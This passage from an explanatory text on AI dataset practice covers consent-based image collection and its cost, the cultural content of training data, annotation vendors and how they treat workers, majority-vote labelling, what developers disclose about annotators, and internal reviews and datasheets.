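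Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. Sony undertakes to act within 30 days, publish a new version of the dataset and email everyone who has downloaded it to tell them to delete the old version. It also tries to replace the withdrawn images. But participants had to accept that withdrawal wouldn't affect software or publications that others had already produced with their data. Sony records who downloads the dataset but doesn't track what they do with it, so it can't be sure they delete the old version.

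Consent was also hard to verify. Sony bought 28,703 images and rejected 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It rejected another 6,868 for poor quality or for failing to meet the specifications. Later it removed 3,848 because it suspected that the person who submitted them was not the person pictured.

Higher payments may have encouraged people to submit photographs of strangers. Vendors offered more for pictures of groups they found harder to recruit, such as older people. The suspicious images showed older people and people with lighter skin more often than the other images did. Removing these images made the dataset harder to balance.

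After these removals, a specialist searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 (3.5%). If the same rate holds for the other 1,617 people, about 57 of them also have pictures that can be found online. Some of these people may have submitted photographs they had already posted, but others may not know they are in the dataset, which is well known for its consent procedures.

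### Whether this method could supply training data

FHIBE is an evaluation dataset, and its terms forbid training models on it except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. This restriction makes it easier to keep the promise that people can withdraw their images, because a company can delete a test image and rerun the test. If the company had trained a model on the image, it would also have to remove the image's influence from the model.

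Cost is a bigger obstacle. The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. The $308,500 alone comes to about $30 for each image that passed the checks. At that rate, 100,000 usable training images would cost $3 million, and a billion would cost $30 billion. Anthropic used more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5.

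Later projects could be cheaper, since they could reuse Sony's forms and wouldn't always need such detailed labels. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a dataset that cost only $1.08 per image, but it didn't include photographs of people. Even at a dollar per image, a project with FHIBE's limit of ten images per person would need at least 100 million participants to reach a billion images.

Images from volunteers are also less varied than scraped ones. People who submit pictures of themselves tend to stand near the camera, in the middle of the frame. On one measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored about 70, compared with 42 for the more varied of two other consent-based datasets and 151 for the most varied scraped dataset. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, which suggests its pictures are easier. A model trained only on pictures like these might struggle with crowds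 or unusual angles.

Sony's method could plausibly supply small training sets for a particular purpose, such as a few hundred speakers with an under-represented accent. It isn't yet a realistic way to obtain pretraining data. Some people hope that artificial images will supply the missing data, and Kahn suggests that they may be the eventual solution. An interviewee in Zhao and colleagues' study was sceptical, because artificial data still follows the patterns of the data used to generate it.

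A good test set can sometimes reduce the need for more training data. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". They traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more pictures of women's faces.

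### Cultural content at each stage of training

The way builders obtain text also affects whose lives and customs a language model learns about. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from ten public datasets. They counted an example as cultural if it involved, for instance, food, festivals, social norms or knowledge of a particular place. The main datasets differed greatly:

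| Dataset | Use in training | How its makers obtained the data | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | Multilingual web crawls | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Learning to follow instructions | Existing and new data, partly artificial | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Learning which replies are better | Users' prompts with feedback from AI | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Learning to reason | Collections that include artificial data | 0.8% |
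| Aya | Learning to follow instructions | Contributions from a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | Learning which replies are better | Contributions from a multilingual community | 50% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline after pretraining in the share of cultural examples, but the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci Instruct. Much of the difference comes from mathematics, which rarely mentions culture and makes up about 42% of the examples they labelled in Dolci Instruct. Without the mathematics, about 18% of Dolci Instruct would be cultural, much the same as UltraFeedback. But the choice of subjects doesn't explain the whole decline, because the cultural share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci Instruct and 36% in UltraFeedback.

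The measurements somewhat exaggerate the drop. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the web but only the users' prompts in the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line question. Human labellers also disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The difference between 65% and 0.8% is probably too large to be an artefact, but a gap of a few percentage points means little.

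A dataset can have a high cultural share and still cover the world unevenly. Of the 50 places that appear most often in CulturaX's cultural content, only one is in Africa and one in South America. Of the cultural content in Spanish that the researchers could link to a place, 32% is linked to Spain and 13% to Mexico, which has far more people. Adding languages brought in more places but soon stopped raising the overall cultural share.

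Sahu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make up for the shortage with existing data. They took a small language model that could already follow instructions and trained it further on only the cultural examples from a translated version of Dolci Instruct. Its accuracy rose by just 0.2 percentage points on questions about social norms and fell by five in mathematics. In a separate experiment, they kept all the examples and labelled them by culture, place and subject. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised accuracy on social norms by eight points but lowered accuracy on cultural knowledge by one. Labels may help a model use the data, but they can't supply facts about places that the data leaves out.

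Somebody has to obtain that material from people who know those places. The Aya dataset shows that people who choose to contribute can produce text with as high a proportion of cultural content as text from the web. But Aya has about 204,000 examples, while CulturaX has more than seven billion documents, and most of the people who wrote them were never asked for consent.

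## Hiring vendors, labelling data and checking quality

Once a team has its photographs, recordings or text, someone usually has to label them. Teams often hire a vendor to do this, but some post small tasks themselves on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Either way, the workers receive the team's instructions but often don't learn what the labels are for, and the team often doesn't learn who the workers are or what they earn.

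### From a client's email to a label

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) give an early account of this chain in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks in mid-2019 at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They held 24 interviews with annotators and managers there, managers at larger vendors, and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. Both companies they visited recruited people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East.

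One of the Sofia projects shows how a client's instructions reach annotators. A local computer vision company wanted a face-recognition model for mobile phones and emailed the vendor a short set of rules. Workers had to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex (male or female), age band and ethnicity. The client allowed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The vendor's founder passed the rules to Ali, an annotator who managed the project, and he briefed the other annotators. They labelled the pictures, Ali corrected the boxes, and the founder did a final check. She didn't know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them had agreed to this use.

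The client's list had no obvious place for people from the Middle East, unless "Caucasian" was meant to cover them. Yet Ali found the work easy and said that nobody had asked him a question about it. Miceli and colleagues interpret this as a sign of power. They argue that clients impose categories, and that workers come to see them as natural because they assume that whoever is paying knows best. An intern at the company gave a more practical explanation, saying that sensitive categories were hard to explain to workers who spoke another language, and that clients would probably prefer a vendor that "doesn't ask too many questions".

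Ali's answer is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers interviewed the Sofia workers in English, which many of them spoke only moderately well, and some gave very simple answers. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies, expecting decisions to be easier to trace there, so it isn't surprising that they found decisions coming from the top. But the client's email, which doesn't depend on the workers' English, shows that the client had chosen the seven ethnicities before the workers started labelling faces.

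### Which questions go back up

Data workers at these two companies could put questions to the client through intermediaries, though people often describe such workers as having no way to ask the client anything. A reviewer in Buenos Aires explained that annotators brought their doubts to her, and she took the ones she couldn't resolve to a team leader. Anything the leader couldn't answer went to a quality analyst and then to the client, who had the final say. In Sofia, the workers asked Ali, and the founder asked the client.

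Workers used this route to find out how to apply categories, and rarely to challenge them. The Buenos Aires reviewer remembered being certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong all along. When asked to define quality, staff at the vendors said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

Some of this deference is sensible. In another Sofia project, workers outlined damage on photographs of cars, and two people can easily disagree about where a dent ends or how bad it is. The client knows which differences matter to its product, so its rule is more useful than each worker's own. Workers also said their jobs were easier with clear instructions and fewer categories. When a prospective client in Buenos Aires let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team found the freedom stressful and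 tried to guess what the client would like. Miceli and colleagues accept that standard rules aren't harmful in themselves. The face project is different because the client had no special knowledge of the ethnicity of the people pictured, who did know it but couldn't be asked.

Workers could also spot more problems if they knew the purpose of the labels. Ali didn't know what product the car photographs were for, and the founder had only a vague idea that it would help insurers. For example, workers who know that a client wants a recogniser for people with speech disabilities can ask about slurred recordings before rejecting them.

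Information about pay doesn't reliably reach clients either. The Buenos Aires company gave its workers steady jobs with benefits, but it paid them the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them well below the poverty line in a year of roughly 54% inflation. A client who asked only whether the company obeyed the law would have been told, truthfully, that it did, and would not have learned that its workers were poor.

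### Judging workers by their ratings and speed

Clients who use online platforms can know even less about the workers. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), by Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, draws on interviews with 52 people in the United States who had posted data tasks on such platforms. Thirty-eight did so for research and 14 for commercial products, and 46 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Graduate students on a methods course did most of the interviews between November 2022 and January 2023, and the researchers discarded 35 other interviews that were unsuitable or of low quality.

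Many of the interviewees assumed that their workers were simply the general public. One admitted to having "no idea" who they were. An exception was a client who regularly exchanged messages with a few workers and learned that they were supplementing disability benefits. Without such contact, clients judged people by proxies, measurable signs that they hoped would indicate good work:

| Proxy | What some clients did | Who might fail it unfairly |
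|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | Required that earlier clients had accepted at least 95%, 98% or 99% of a worker's tasks | Workers whose clients had rejected sound work |
| Experience | Required 50, 100 or 1,000 completed tasks | Capable newcomers |
| English | Admitted only native speakers, or only people in mainly English-speaking countries | Fluent speakers from elsewhere |
| Speed | Rejected work done much faster than in the client's own trials | Workers with a lot of practice |
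| Agreement | Rejected answers that differed from the most common one | People with a minority view or dialect |

Clients have reason to check, since some people click at random to get paid. But clients set different thresholds. A worker with five rejections in 200 tasks has a rating of 97.5%, which is enough for a client who asks for 95% but not for one who asks for 98%. To reach 99%, the worker would need to complete 300 more tasks without a rejection. Rothschild and colleagues report that workers in this position take very badly paid tasks to repair their ratings, sometimes after a client has rejected good work to avoid paying for it.

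Many clients also guessed at pay. Eleven estimated how long a task would take and paid their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, for that time. Another 11 chose an amount that seemed about right, such as 50 cents. A client who expects a task to take five minutes and offers a dollar intends to pay $12 an hour. If the task takes ten minutes, the worker earns $6 an hour, and the client may still believe the pay is fair.

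Clients who understand why the mix of workers matters may still do nothing about it. For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 44. They had thoughtful ideas about annotator diversity but rarely planned for it. They couldn't see how annotators were hired, and they struggled to decide how to handle differences among workers. Some treated diversity as a kind of bias to correct. Kapania and colleagues attribute this to a belief that good data is neutral and objective, and that a worker's background should therefore make no difference.

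### How backgrounds enter the labels

For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collected and labelled images. They found that workers' positionality affected both which images they collected and how they labelled them. Social biases entered the data when clients' instructions didn't explicitly address positionality. For example, if a client asks only for pictures of "formal clothing", one worker may send suits and another saris. Both have followed the instruction, but the client may mistake the difference for carelessness.

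This is compatible with the earlier finding that clients impose their meanings on workers, because both can happen in one project. The client in Sofia decided that there were seven ethnicities, and the workers decided which faces looked Latino. More detailed instructions replace some of the worker's judgement with the client's, so background still influences the labels, but more of that influence comes from the client. Scheuerman and colleagues want builders to accept this and make the viewpoints behind a label visible.

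Evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels extends beyond images. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They cite research in which annotators flagged hate speech more readily when it targeted their own racial group, and other research in which men rating how safe a street felt missed risks that women perceived. They also describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own, because a rejected answer costs them money. Agreement between workers may therefore partly measure how well they guess what the client wants.

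Munir and colleagues conclude that the field wrongly treats disagreement among labellers as noise. More than half of the papers they reviewed come from two conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers tend to be interested in this problem, so the review is weak evidence of how often ordinary builders make the mistake. It is much better evidence that the mistake occurs in many kinds of labelling.

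### What a majority vote can hide

The usual way to settle a disagreement is to ask several people and keep the most common answer. Suppose that one fifth of annotators belong to a group whose members call a certain phrase offensive 90% of the time. Everyone else calls it offensive 20% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator says "offensive" is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

With five annotators, the majority says "offensive" if three, four or five of them do. If each says it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

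10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Invented example: who the five annotators are | Chance that each says "offensive" | Chance that the majority does |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen at random from everyone | 34% | about 22% |
| All from the group | 90% | about 99% |
| All from outside the group | 20% | about 6% |

The phrase will probably enter the dataset as harmless, although almost any panel drawn from the group would have called it offensive. About a third of randomly chosen panels include nobody from the group. Adding annotators makes the mislabelling more likely, because the majority on a larger random panel more reliably matches what most people think. With 11 annotators, the chance of an "offensive" majority falls to about 13%.

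That may be what the client wants to know. If the question is whether most people find the phrase offensive, the majority's "no" is correct. If the client wants to protect the people at whom the phrase is aimed, it has to ask them. Members of the group aren't always right, and even here they disagree among themselves one time in ten. But if the client never decides which question it is asking, the size of the group determines the outcome.

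Majority voting works well when a question has the same correct answer for everyone. Suppose annotators have to say whether a photograph shows a bicycle, and each is right 80% of the time. A majority vote among five annotators is then right about 94% of the time, and one among 11 is right about 99% of the time. This depends on each annotator being more likely to be right than wrong, and on annotators making their mistakes independently. If an instruction leads everyone to count scooters as bicycles, adding more votes won't correct the mistake.

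It is getting harder to ensure that workers judge labels independently, because many now check labels suggested by a model. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which people tended to confirm a plausible suggestion when disagreeing took more effort. Five workers who approve the same suggested label may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A client can test for this by showing some workers the item without the suggestion and comparing the answers.

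### When high agreement is a bad sign

Clients often use annotator agreement to judge workers as well as labels. In the invented example, two randomly chosen annotators would give the phrase the same label about 55% of the time. But a member of the group would agree with a random colleague only 37% of the time, compared with about 60% for anyone else. If a client dismissed everyone who agreed with colleagues less than half the time, the whole group would go. Agreement among the remaining workers would rise to 68%, which would make the dataset look better.

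Real workers label many items, most of them uncontroversial, so the gap between the two sets of workers would usually be smaller. Even so, a client who regularly removes the lowest scorers will remove members of the group more often than others. Outsiders can look for this if the builders report how many workers and items they removed for disagreement. A high agreement score is hard to interpret without those numbers.

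*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains its rules for handling disagreement between annotators. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons between two replies from language models. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that agreed most, and removed the comparison if even those were more than two points apart.

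Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records that the second reply is better, so the two people who clearly preferred the first reply have no effect on the result. If only three people had scored the pair, giving −2, 2 and 2, the team would have removed it. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to removing outlying scores and disputed comparisons.

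One reason to filter out examples on which annotators disagree widely is that the disagreement may mean the task is too subjective or the annotators missed something. This is often true for code, where the filter probably removes many mistakes. For a question about whether a reply is respectful, the filter may remove cases where people from different backgrounds judge the reply differently. A builder could use the filter for code and keep every score for questions of manners, religion or politics.

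### How quality filters can remove a dialect

One builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues described how filters on scraped text can delete writing in African-American English. Checks on workers can similarly keep dialect speakers' judgements out of labelled data. For example, a client hiring people to judge whether sentences are correct English might admit only residents of certain countries who pass a language test in which every non-standard form counts as an error. Most people who speak a dialect can pass by giving the expected answers, but in doing so they learn which answers the client wants.

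Suppose a client asks five workers whether the sentence "She be working late" is correct. In African-American English it means that she often works late, and speakers of the dialect use this construction according to regular rules. One worker knows this and marks the sentence as correct, but the other four mark it as wrong. The client records the sentence as wrong and rejects the first worker's answer. After enough such rejections, that worker's approval rating falls too low for the next client's tasks. The dataset now labels correct usage in the dialect as an error, and fewer workers who know the dialect will label the next batch.

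Each part of this story matches something clients described to Rothschild and colleagues, who argue that a preference for native speakers overlooks the variety of English that might be valuable in a dataset. One client even tried to identify workers' ethnic background from the way they wrote. But the interviews don't measure how many dialect speakers such filters remove. If workers agreed to say whether they speak the dialect, a client could find out by comparing the rejection rates of those who do and those who don't. It could also have speakers of the dialect write the test questions and judge the sentences.

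Language requirements can also narrow a multilingual dataset. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words. In the multilingual part of the dataset, this would have excluded people who were fluent in Korean or Vietnamese but couldn't write English. That part covers 13 languages in proportions that reflect an existing collection of chatbot conversations, with Chinese at about 30%. None of the 13 is indigenous to Africa, though some, such as French, are spoken there because of colonial rule.

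### What a client can put in the contract

A client has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. For *AIMS.AU*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 5,700 statements in which companies operating under Australian law describe their efforts against modern slavery. They assessed several vendors and insisted on legal and ethical clauses about procurement, subcontracting, modern slavery and diversity, to make sure the vendor paid and treated its annotators fairly. The vendor they chose used mostly university students and graduates.

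Bora and colleagues, who worked on a dataset about abuses in supply chains, estimate that their vendor received at least $18 per hour of annotation. They strongly believe that workers earned a fair wage after the vendor had covered its costs, but they didn't know the exact wage and had asked the vendor for a better estimate. If the vendor kept half for managers, software and profit, a worker would have earned $9 an hour, which might be generous or illegal, depending on the country. A stronger contract clause would set a minimum for what each worker receives and let the client check a sample of payments.

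The project gave workers better ways to raise problems than many projects do. The vendor tested the instructions and labelled a small sample before the main work began. Annotators could mark an answer as unclear if they explained why, and the team used these explanations to improve early versions of the instructions. In the first phase, the team also checked ten statements a week and sent back corrections. When errors revealed a fault in the instructions for some questions, the team had about 1,000 statements labelled again. A client who wants this kind of feedback has to budget for the repeated work, or the vendor will have a good reason not to report problems.

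The published results also show where the labels are less certain. On average, 73% of the sentences that either annotator selected were selected by both. This overlap was 94% for the question about whether a company had consulted the firms it owned, but only 53% for the question about how it reduced the risk of slavery. When two annotators agreed too little, a third corrected their answers. This correction is reasonable for questions about what a law requires, although the researchers acknowledge that even experts interpret the requirements differently.

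Wang and colleagues mainly set conditions about annotators' skill. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Scientific work required a relevant degree, coding required experience as a software engineer, and multilingual work required fluency. Annotators could search the internet but couldn't use language models. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

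These conditions show that clients can influence whom a vendor hires. If a contract can require thousands of people with particular degrees and jobs, it can also require some who speak a certain dialect or belong to a group insulted in the data. The vendor would have to ask about such traits carefully, and could give the client totals without names. Finding these people may cost more, as finding engineers does.

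The choice of vendor can affect the labels too. Scale AI's annotators tended to express clear preferences, while Translated's more often said that one reply was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier and produced more similar replies. A client could separate these explanations by giving both vendors the same few hundred items.

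Clients who use a platform instead of a vendor can still make commitments to workers. Rothschild and colleagues recommend paying workers for time spent on qualification tests, telling them the acceptance criteria and letting them appeal rejections. A client could also promise never to reject an answer to an opinion question merely because it was unusual.

### Why clients outsource, and what it costs them

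The best reason to outsource is scale. The NVIDIA dataset needed more than 120,000 judgements, even counting only the three scores kept for each comparison. The modern slavery project took over a year and a half to label more than 800,000 sentences, and its own specialists labelled just 100 of the statements. Bora and colleagues considered it impractical to assemble enough trained experts for the rest. Many research teams would have no dataset if they had to employ every annotator themselves.

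Outsourcing can also benefit workers. Most of the Sofia freelancers were satisfied with their pay and liked the flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work. For refugees who don't speak the local language, such a job may be better than the alternatives. These benefits give clients a reason to improve the terms of the work rather than simply cancel the contract.

Clients also want confidentiality, because a competitor could learn from their categories and instructions. The client with the car photographs regarded its labels as a strategic advantage and asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish them. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep detailed instructions from the public, but a much weaker reason for not telling workers who have already seen the instructions what the labels are for. The client could have told the workers that the labels would help insurers assess damage, and made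 them promise not to repeat it.

Clients who outsource lose contact with the people who look most closely at the data. Competition between vendors makes this worse. In Buenos Aires, the prospective client with the petrol station footage gave the same trial job to several companies and planned to hire the best. The quality analyst there worried about having one person count each type of vehicle unchecked, but she expected the client to refuse to pay for a second check. Managers at larger vendors confirmed that clients showed little interest in ethical precautions that would cost them money.

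A client could have a vendor label simple objects such as bicycles, and work directly with a smaller, well-paid panel on questions where labellers' backgrounds matter. The client's own staff could also label a hundred items before sending out the instructions. They are more likely to notice problems with a list of seven ethnicities if they have had to use it to classify strangers.

### What AI developers disclose about annotators

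Outsiders can learn less about the annotators behind leading chatbots than about those behind many public datasets. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what five companies had published about six families of language models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It asked the same ten questions of each, including how the company chose and trained its annotators, and found that most of the useful answers dated from 2022 and 2023.

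OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, disclosed an unusual amount about its 40 contractors, who were hired through Upwork and Scale AI. About half were Southeast Asian, 17% were American, three quarters were under 35 and 90% had a degree. OpenAI published the guidelines it gave them and explained that it had selected people partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. The workers who taught the model what people prefer had therefore already shown that they shared many of the researchers' preferences. Anthropic reported the same year that it had not selected workers for agreement, in the hope of getting more varied opinions, but all of them lived in the United States and 68% were White.

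Later documents contain far less about annotators. Chalkidis found no further details about them in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5. Meta described how it tested the people who wrote example replies for Llama 2, but not how many annotators it had or who they were. Google said its data collection for Gemini followed good practice based on guidelines from Partnership on AI. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about hiring or preparing annotators. For Claude 3, Anthropic said that outside platforms engaged and managed its data workers, and it listed the kinds of tasks they did.

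The survey covers models released up to August 2025. Anthropic mentions wellbeing standards in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. These are a useful commitment, but outsiders would need to see their wording and some evidence of enforcement to know what workers gain from them.

Chalkidis offers several explanations for the decline besides secrecy. Companies now devote their reports to new abilities and test results, may have little new to say about human feedback, and increasingly train models on judgements made by other models. Meta wrote that models had generated most of the data for Llama 3's later training. If people do less of the labelling, shorter descriptions of them are partly justified. But each answer from the remaining labellers may have more influence, since a model that judges replies has usually learned from human judgements at some point.

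A need for secrecy also can't explain all the missing information. A competitor would gain very little from knowing the lowest wage that a chatbot's annotators received, or how many of their answers the developer discarded for disagreeing with the majority. NVIDIA named its vendors, published its guidelines and gave the number of annotators and countries for HelpSteer3-Preference, although it had less to protect than a company with a private dataset because it was giving the data away.

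## Reviewing, documenting and maintaining the dataset

Once workers have labelled the data, somebody has to decide whether a model may be trained on it. Some companies decide this in an internal review, where people outside the project question the team and examine its evidence. The team may also fill in a datasheet, a structured document that states why and how it made the dataset, what the dataset contains and how others should use it. After release, the dataset needs a maintainer to correct errors and remove data when people withdraw consent, often for years after the project's budget has run out.

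### How an internal review works

Companies run these reviews in different ways. A thorough review of a speech dataset might have six steps:

1. A company rule triggers the review. For example, every team that plans to collect data about people may have to request one, and to request another if it later wants to use research recordings in a product.
2. The reviewer asks whom the product will serve, how many speakers the team will record from each group, what the consent form allows, what the data workers will earn and who will maintain the dataset.
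3. The team provides evidence, such as the recruitment plan, the consent form and the vendor's contract. Later it adds counts of the speakers it recorded and the recordings it discarded.
4. Someone who doesn't report to the product manager checks this evidence and consults an expert where necessary, such as a speech therapist.
5. The reviewer approves the dataset, approves it on conditions, restricts it to certain uses, sends it back for changes or refuses it.
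6. If the team disagrees, it can appeal to a senior manager who has no stake in the launch date and who gives reasons in writing.

Conditional approval is easy to abuse because there may be no later check on whether the team met the conditions. Reviewers can prevent this by making each condition a requirement for launch, if the company lets them delay a launch.

The SMACTR framework, which Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, also assigns the review to company employees outside the team under review. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) explain that outside reviewers have less reason to favour the company, but trade secrecy may keep them from seeing how a system works, and they can usually test it only once it is in use.

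Madaio and colleagues studied how product teams plan to measure their own systems' performance separately for different groups. Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies took part. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops in which the team planned these measurements. Seven of the ten teams completed the workshops.

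The teams had trouble choosing how to measure performance, deciding which groups mattered most and finding data to test with. They had little contact with the people their systems would affect, and business priorities led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Because companies wanted to launch systems in many places at once, teams also had to guess who was marginalised in countries they knew little about.

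The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of the seven had discussed the topic by the second workshop. This is useful evidence because it shows what people did rather than what they said they valued. Some teams had other fairness work under way, and a researcher's exercise is easier to neglect than a manager's request. But the researchers had recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so other teams may well have done even less.

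Newer studies describe more established procedures. Deng and colleagues report that many fairness specialists in a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues had built dedicated systems for fairness testing. However, Deng and colleagues still describe leaving responsible AI work until just before launch or later as a common failure.

### Why the date of a review matters

Suppose a team plans to record 500 speakers, and only 12 of them are over seventy. Younger speakers cost $100 each, and older speakers cost $150 because someone has to visit them at home. If a reviewer sees the plan before recording starts, the team can replace 80 younger speakers with older ones for an extra $4,000. If the reviewer first sees the dataset after labelling, adding 80 older speakers will cost $12,000, and the team will have to reopen the vendor's contract and miss its delivery date. Adding a warning to the documentation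 costs almost nothing, so a late review will probably lead to a warning instead of more recordings.

Something similar happened to the team that filmed people, mostly men, assembling furniture. The team was short of time and money and "didn't want to throw out data that we'd already collected", according to a member quoted in Orr and Crawford's *The social construction of datasets* (2024), a second paper based on their 18 interviews from 2022.

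A warning can still be useful, because another company that wants a recogniser for care homes may read it and look for different data. A late review can also find problems that nobody could have seen in the plan, such as a high rate of discarded recordings for one group. A company that can afford only two reviews could hold one before recruitment and one after a small pilot batch, while there is still money to change the sample.

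The timing matters less for scraped text, because a team can filter it again with some extra computing. The makers of C4, a collection of web text, removed pages that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. One of them told Orr and Crawford that the team left the list unchanged to avoid imposing its own beliefs. The filter disproportionately removed health information for LGBTQ+ people and text in marginalised dialects of English. A reviewer who read a few hundred of the deleted pages could have noticed this, and the team could have corrected the filter before release.

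### What a datasheet can reveal or hide

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelling it on the documents that accompany electronic components. Its questions range from why a dataset was made to how it is maintained. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues added questions about speech, including accents, dialects and speech impairments. They based these questions on a review of 178 studies and 220 speech datasets, only 3% of which included non-binary speakers.

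A short datasheet for the invented speech dataset might look like this if the team had kept to its original plan:

| Question | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Why did you make the dataset? | To train a recogniser for spoken commands in British English |
| Where do the speakers come from? | 310 from England, 90 from Scotland, 60 from Wales and 40 from Northern Ireland |
| How old are they? | 12 of the 500 are over seventy, too few to test how well a recogniser works for this age group |
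| What kind of speech did you record? | 20 sentences from each speaker, all read from a script |
| What did you remove? | 140 poor-quality recordings |
| What did the speakers agree to? | Research and commercial use, with a right to withdraw until release |
| Who maintains the dataset? | The speech data team, until March 2028 |

The entry on age identifies a gap by giving a number and explaining what the data can't be used for as a result, so a reader can decide whether to look for more data. The entry on speech style is also useful, because people tend to speak more formally and carefully when they read aloud.

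The entry on removed recordings is true but hides a gap in the dataset. Suppose that 74 of the 140 removed recordings came from four people with slurred speech. These four made 80 recordings in total, so the team kept only six of them but still counts all four people among its 500 speakers. A reader would assume that the team had deleted some noisy files. The team could improve the entry by stating that transcribers could not understand the recordings, that more than half came from four speakers, and that nobody had asked the speakers about speech impairments.

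An outsider can't detect this from the datasheet alone. With access to the data, they could count the recordings left for each speaker and ask about anyone with far fewer than 20. Counts from before and after cleaning are therefore worth requesting, especially where a team describes the cleaning only briefly.

Some companies use checklists instead of datasheets, or alongside them. A checklist names tasks to complete, such as testing the recogniser on older speakers. Deng and colleagues report that teams in earlier studies rarely used fairness checklists. However, they also report that in a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues, data scientists and product managers adapted the checklist items and built them into their ordinary work.

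### Why practitioners found documentation a burden

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied 14 people at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They interviewed each person, then asked them to describe a dataset they had recently used on a 15-page form with 51 questions from the original datasheet. They then interviewed each person again about the experience.

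Many participants thought documentation would be useful, particularly when someone left a team and took their knowledge with them. One team had begun keeping simple records after it couldn't use a valuable dataset because nobody had written down where it came from. But participants felt that documentation took time from tasks their employer valued more, and one said that nobody rewarded them for filling out paperwork.

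Heger and colleagues analysed 11 completed forms and found that most answers lacked detail. Only one form was detailed throughout. Its author spent five to six hours on it, including one or two on the datasheet questions, and used the rest to note where the company already kept the information, as the researchers had requested for their study. Other participants spent between half an hour and three hours. One said that a person could probably finish with one-line answers and "still be okay".

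People who trained models also often didn't know how someone else had collected the data, and trusted that the earlier team had done it properly. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Ten of the 14 participants had chosen data that arrived continuously, although Gebru and colleagues had designed the form for datasets that rarely change. These ten struggled with basic questions such as how many examples there were.

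Heger and colleagues worried most that participants saw little connection between the form and fairness. The form asks about demographic groups, consent, pay and possible harm, but participants didn't relate these questions to responsible AI until the researchers prompted them, sometimes more than once. When the form asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five people gave some version of "no". Others mentioned only uses that a policy or regulation ruled out. They were mainly interested in whether they had permission to use the data, and much less in whether using it might hurt someone.

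The study probably makes datasheets look somewhat worse than they would in normal use. The researchers deliberately gave everyone the full list of questions, without adapting it to their data or advising them when to answer each one. Participants were also unpaid volunteers. Still, many companies would introduce a form in much the same way, by emailing it to busy people after they have made the dataset.

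Many participants wanted software to fill in the form. Software could supply counts, dates and file sizes, but a team would have to explain why it recruited so few older people, and automating every answer would defeat the form's aim of making builders think. A company could automate the counts and leave people with five or six questions that require judgement. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes software that extracts documentation from the papers that introduce datasets. It can save typing, but it can't recover facts missing from those papers.

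### Performance targets and box-ticking

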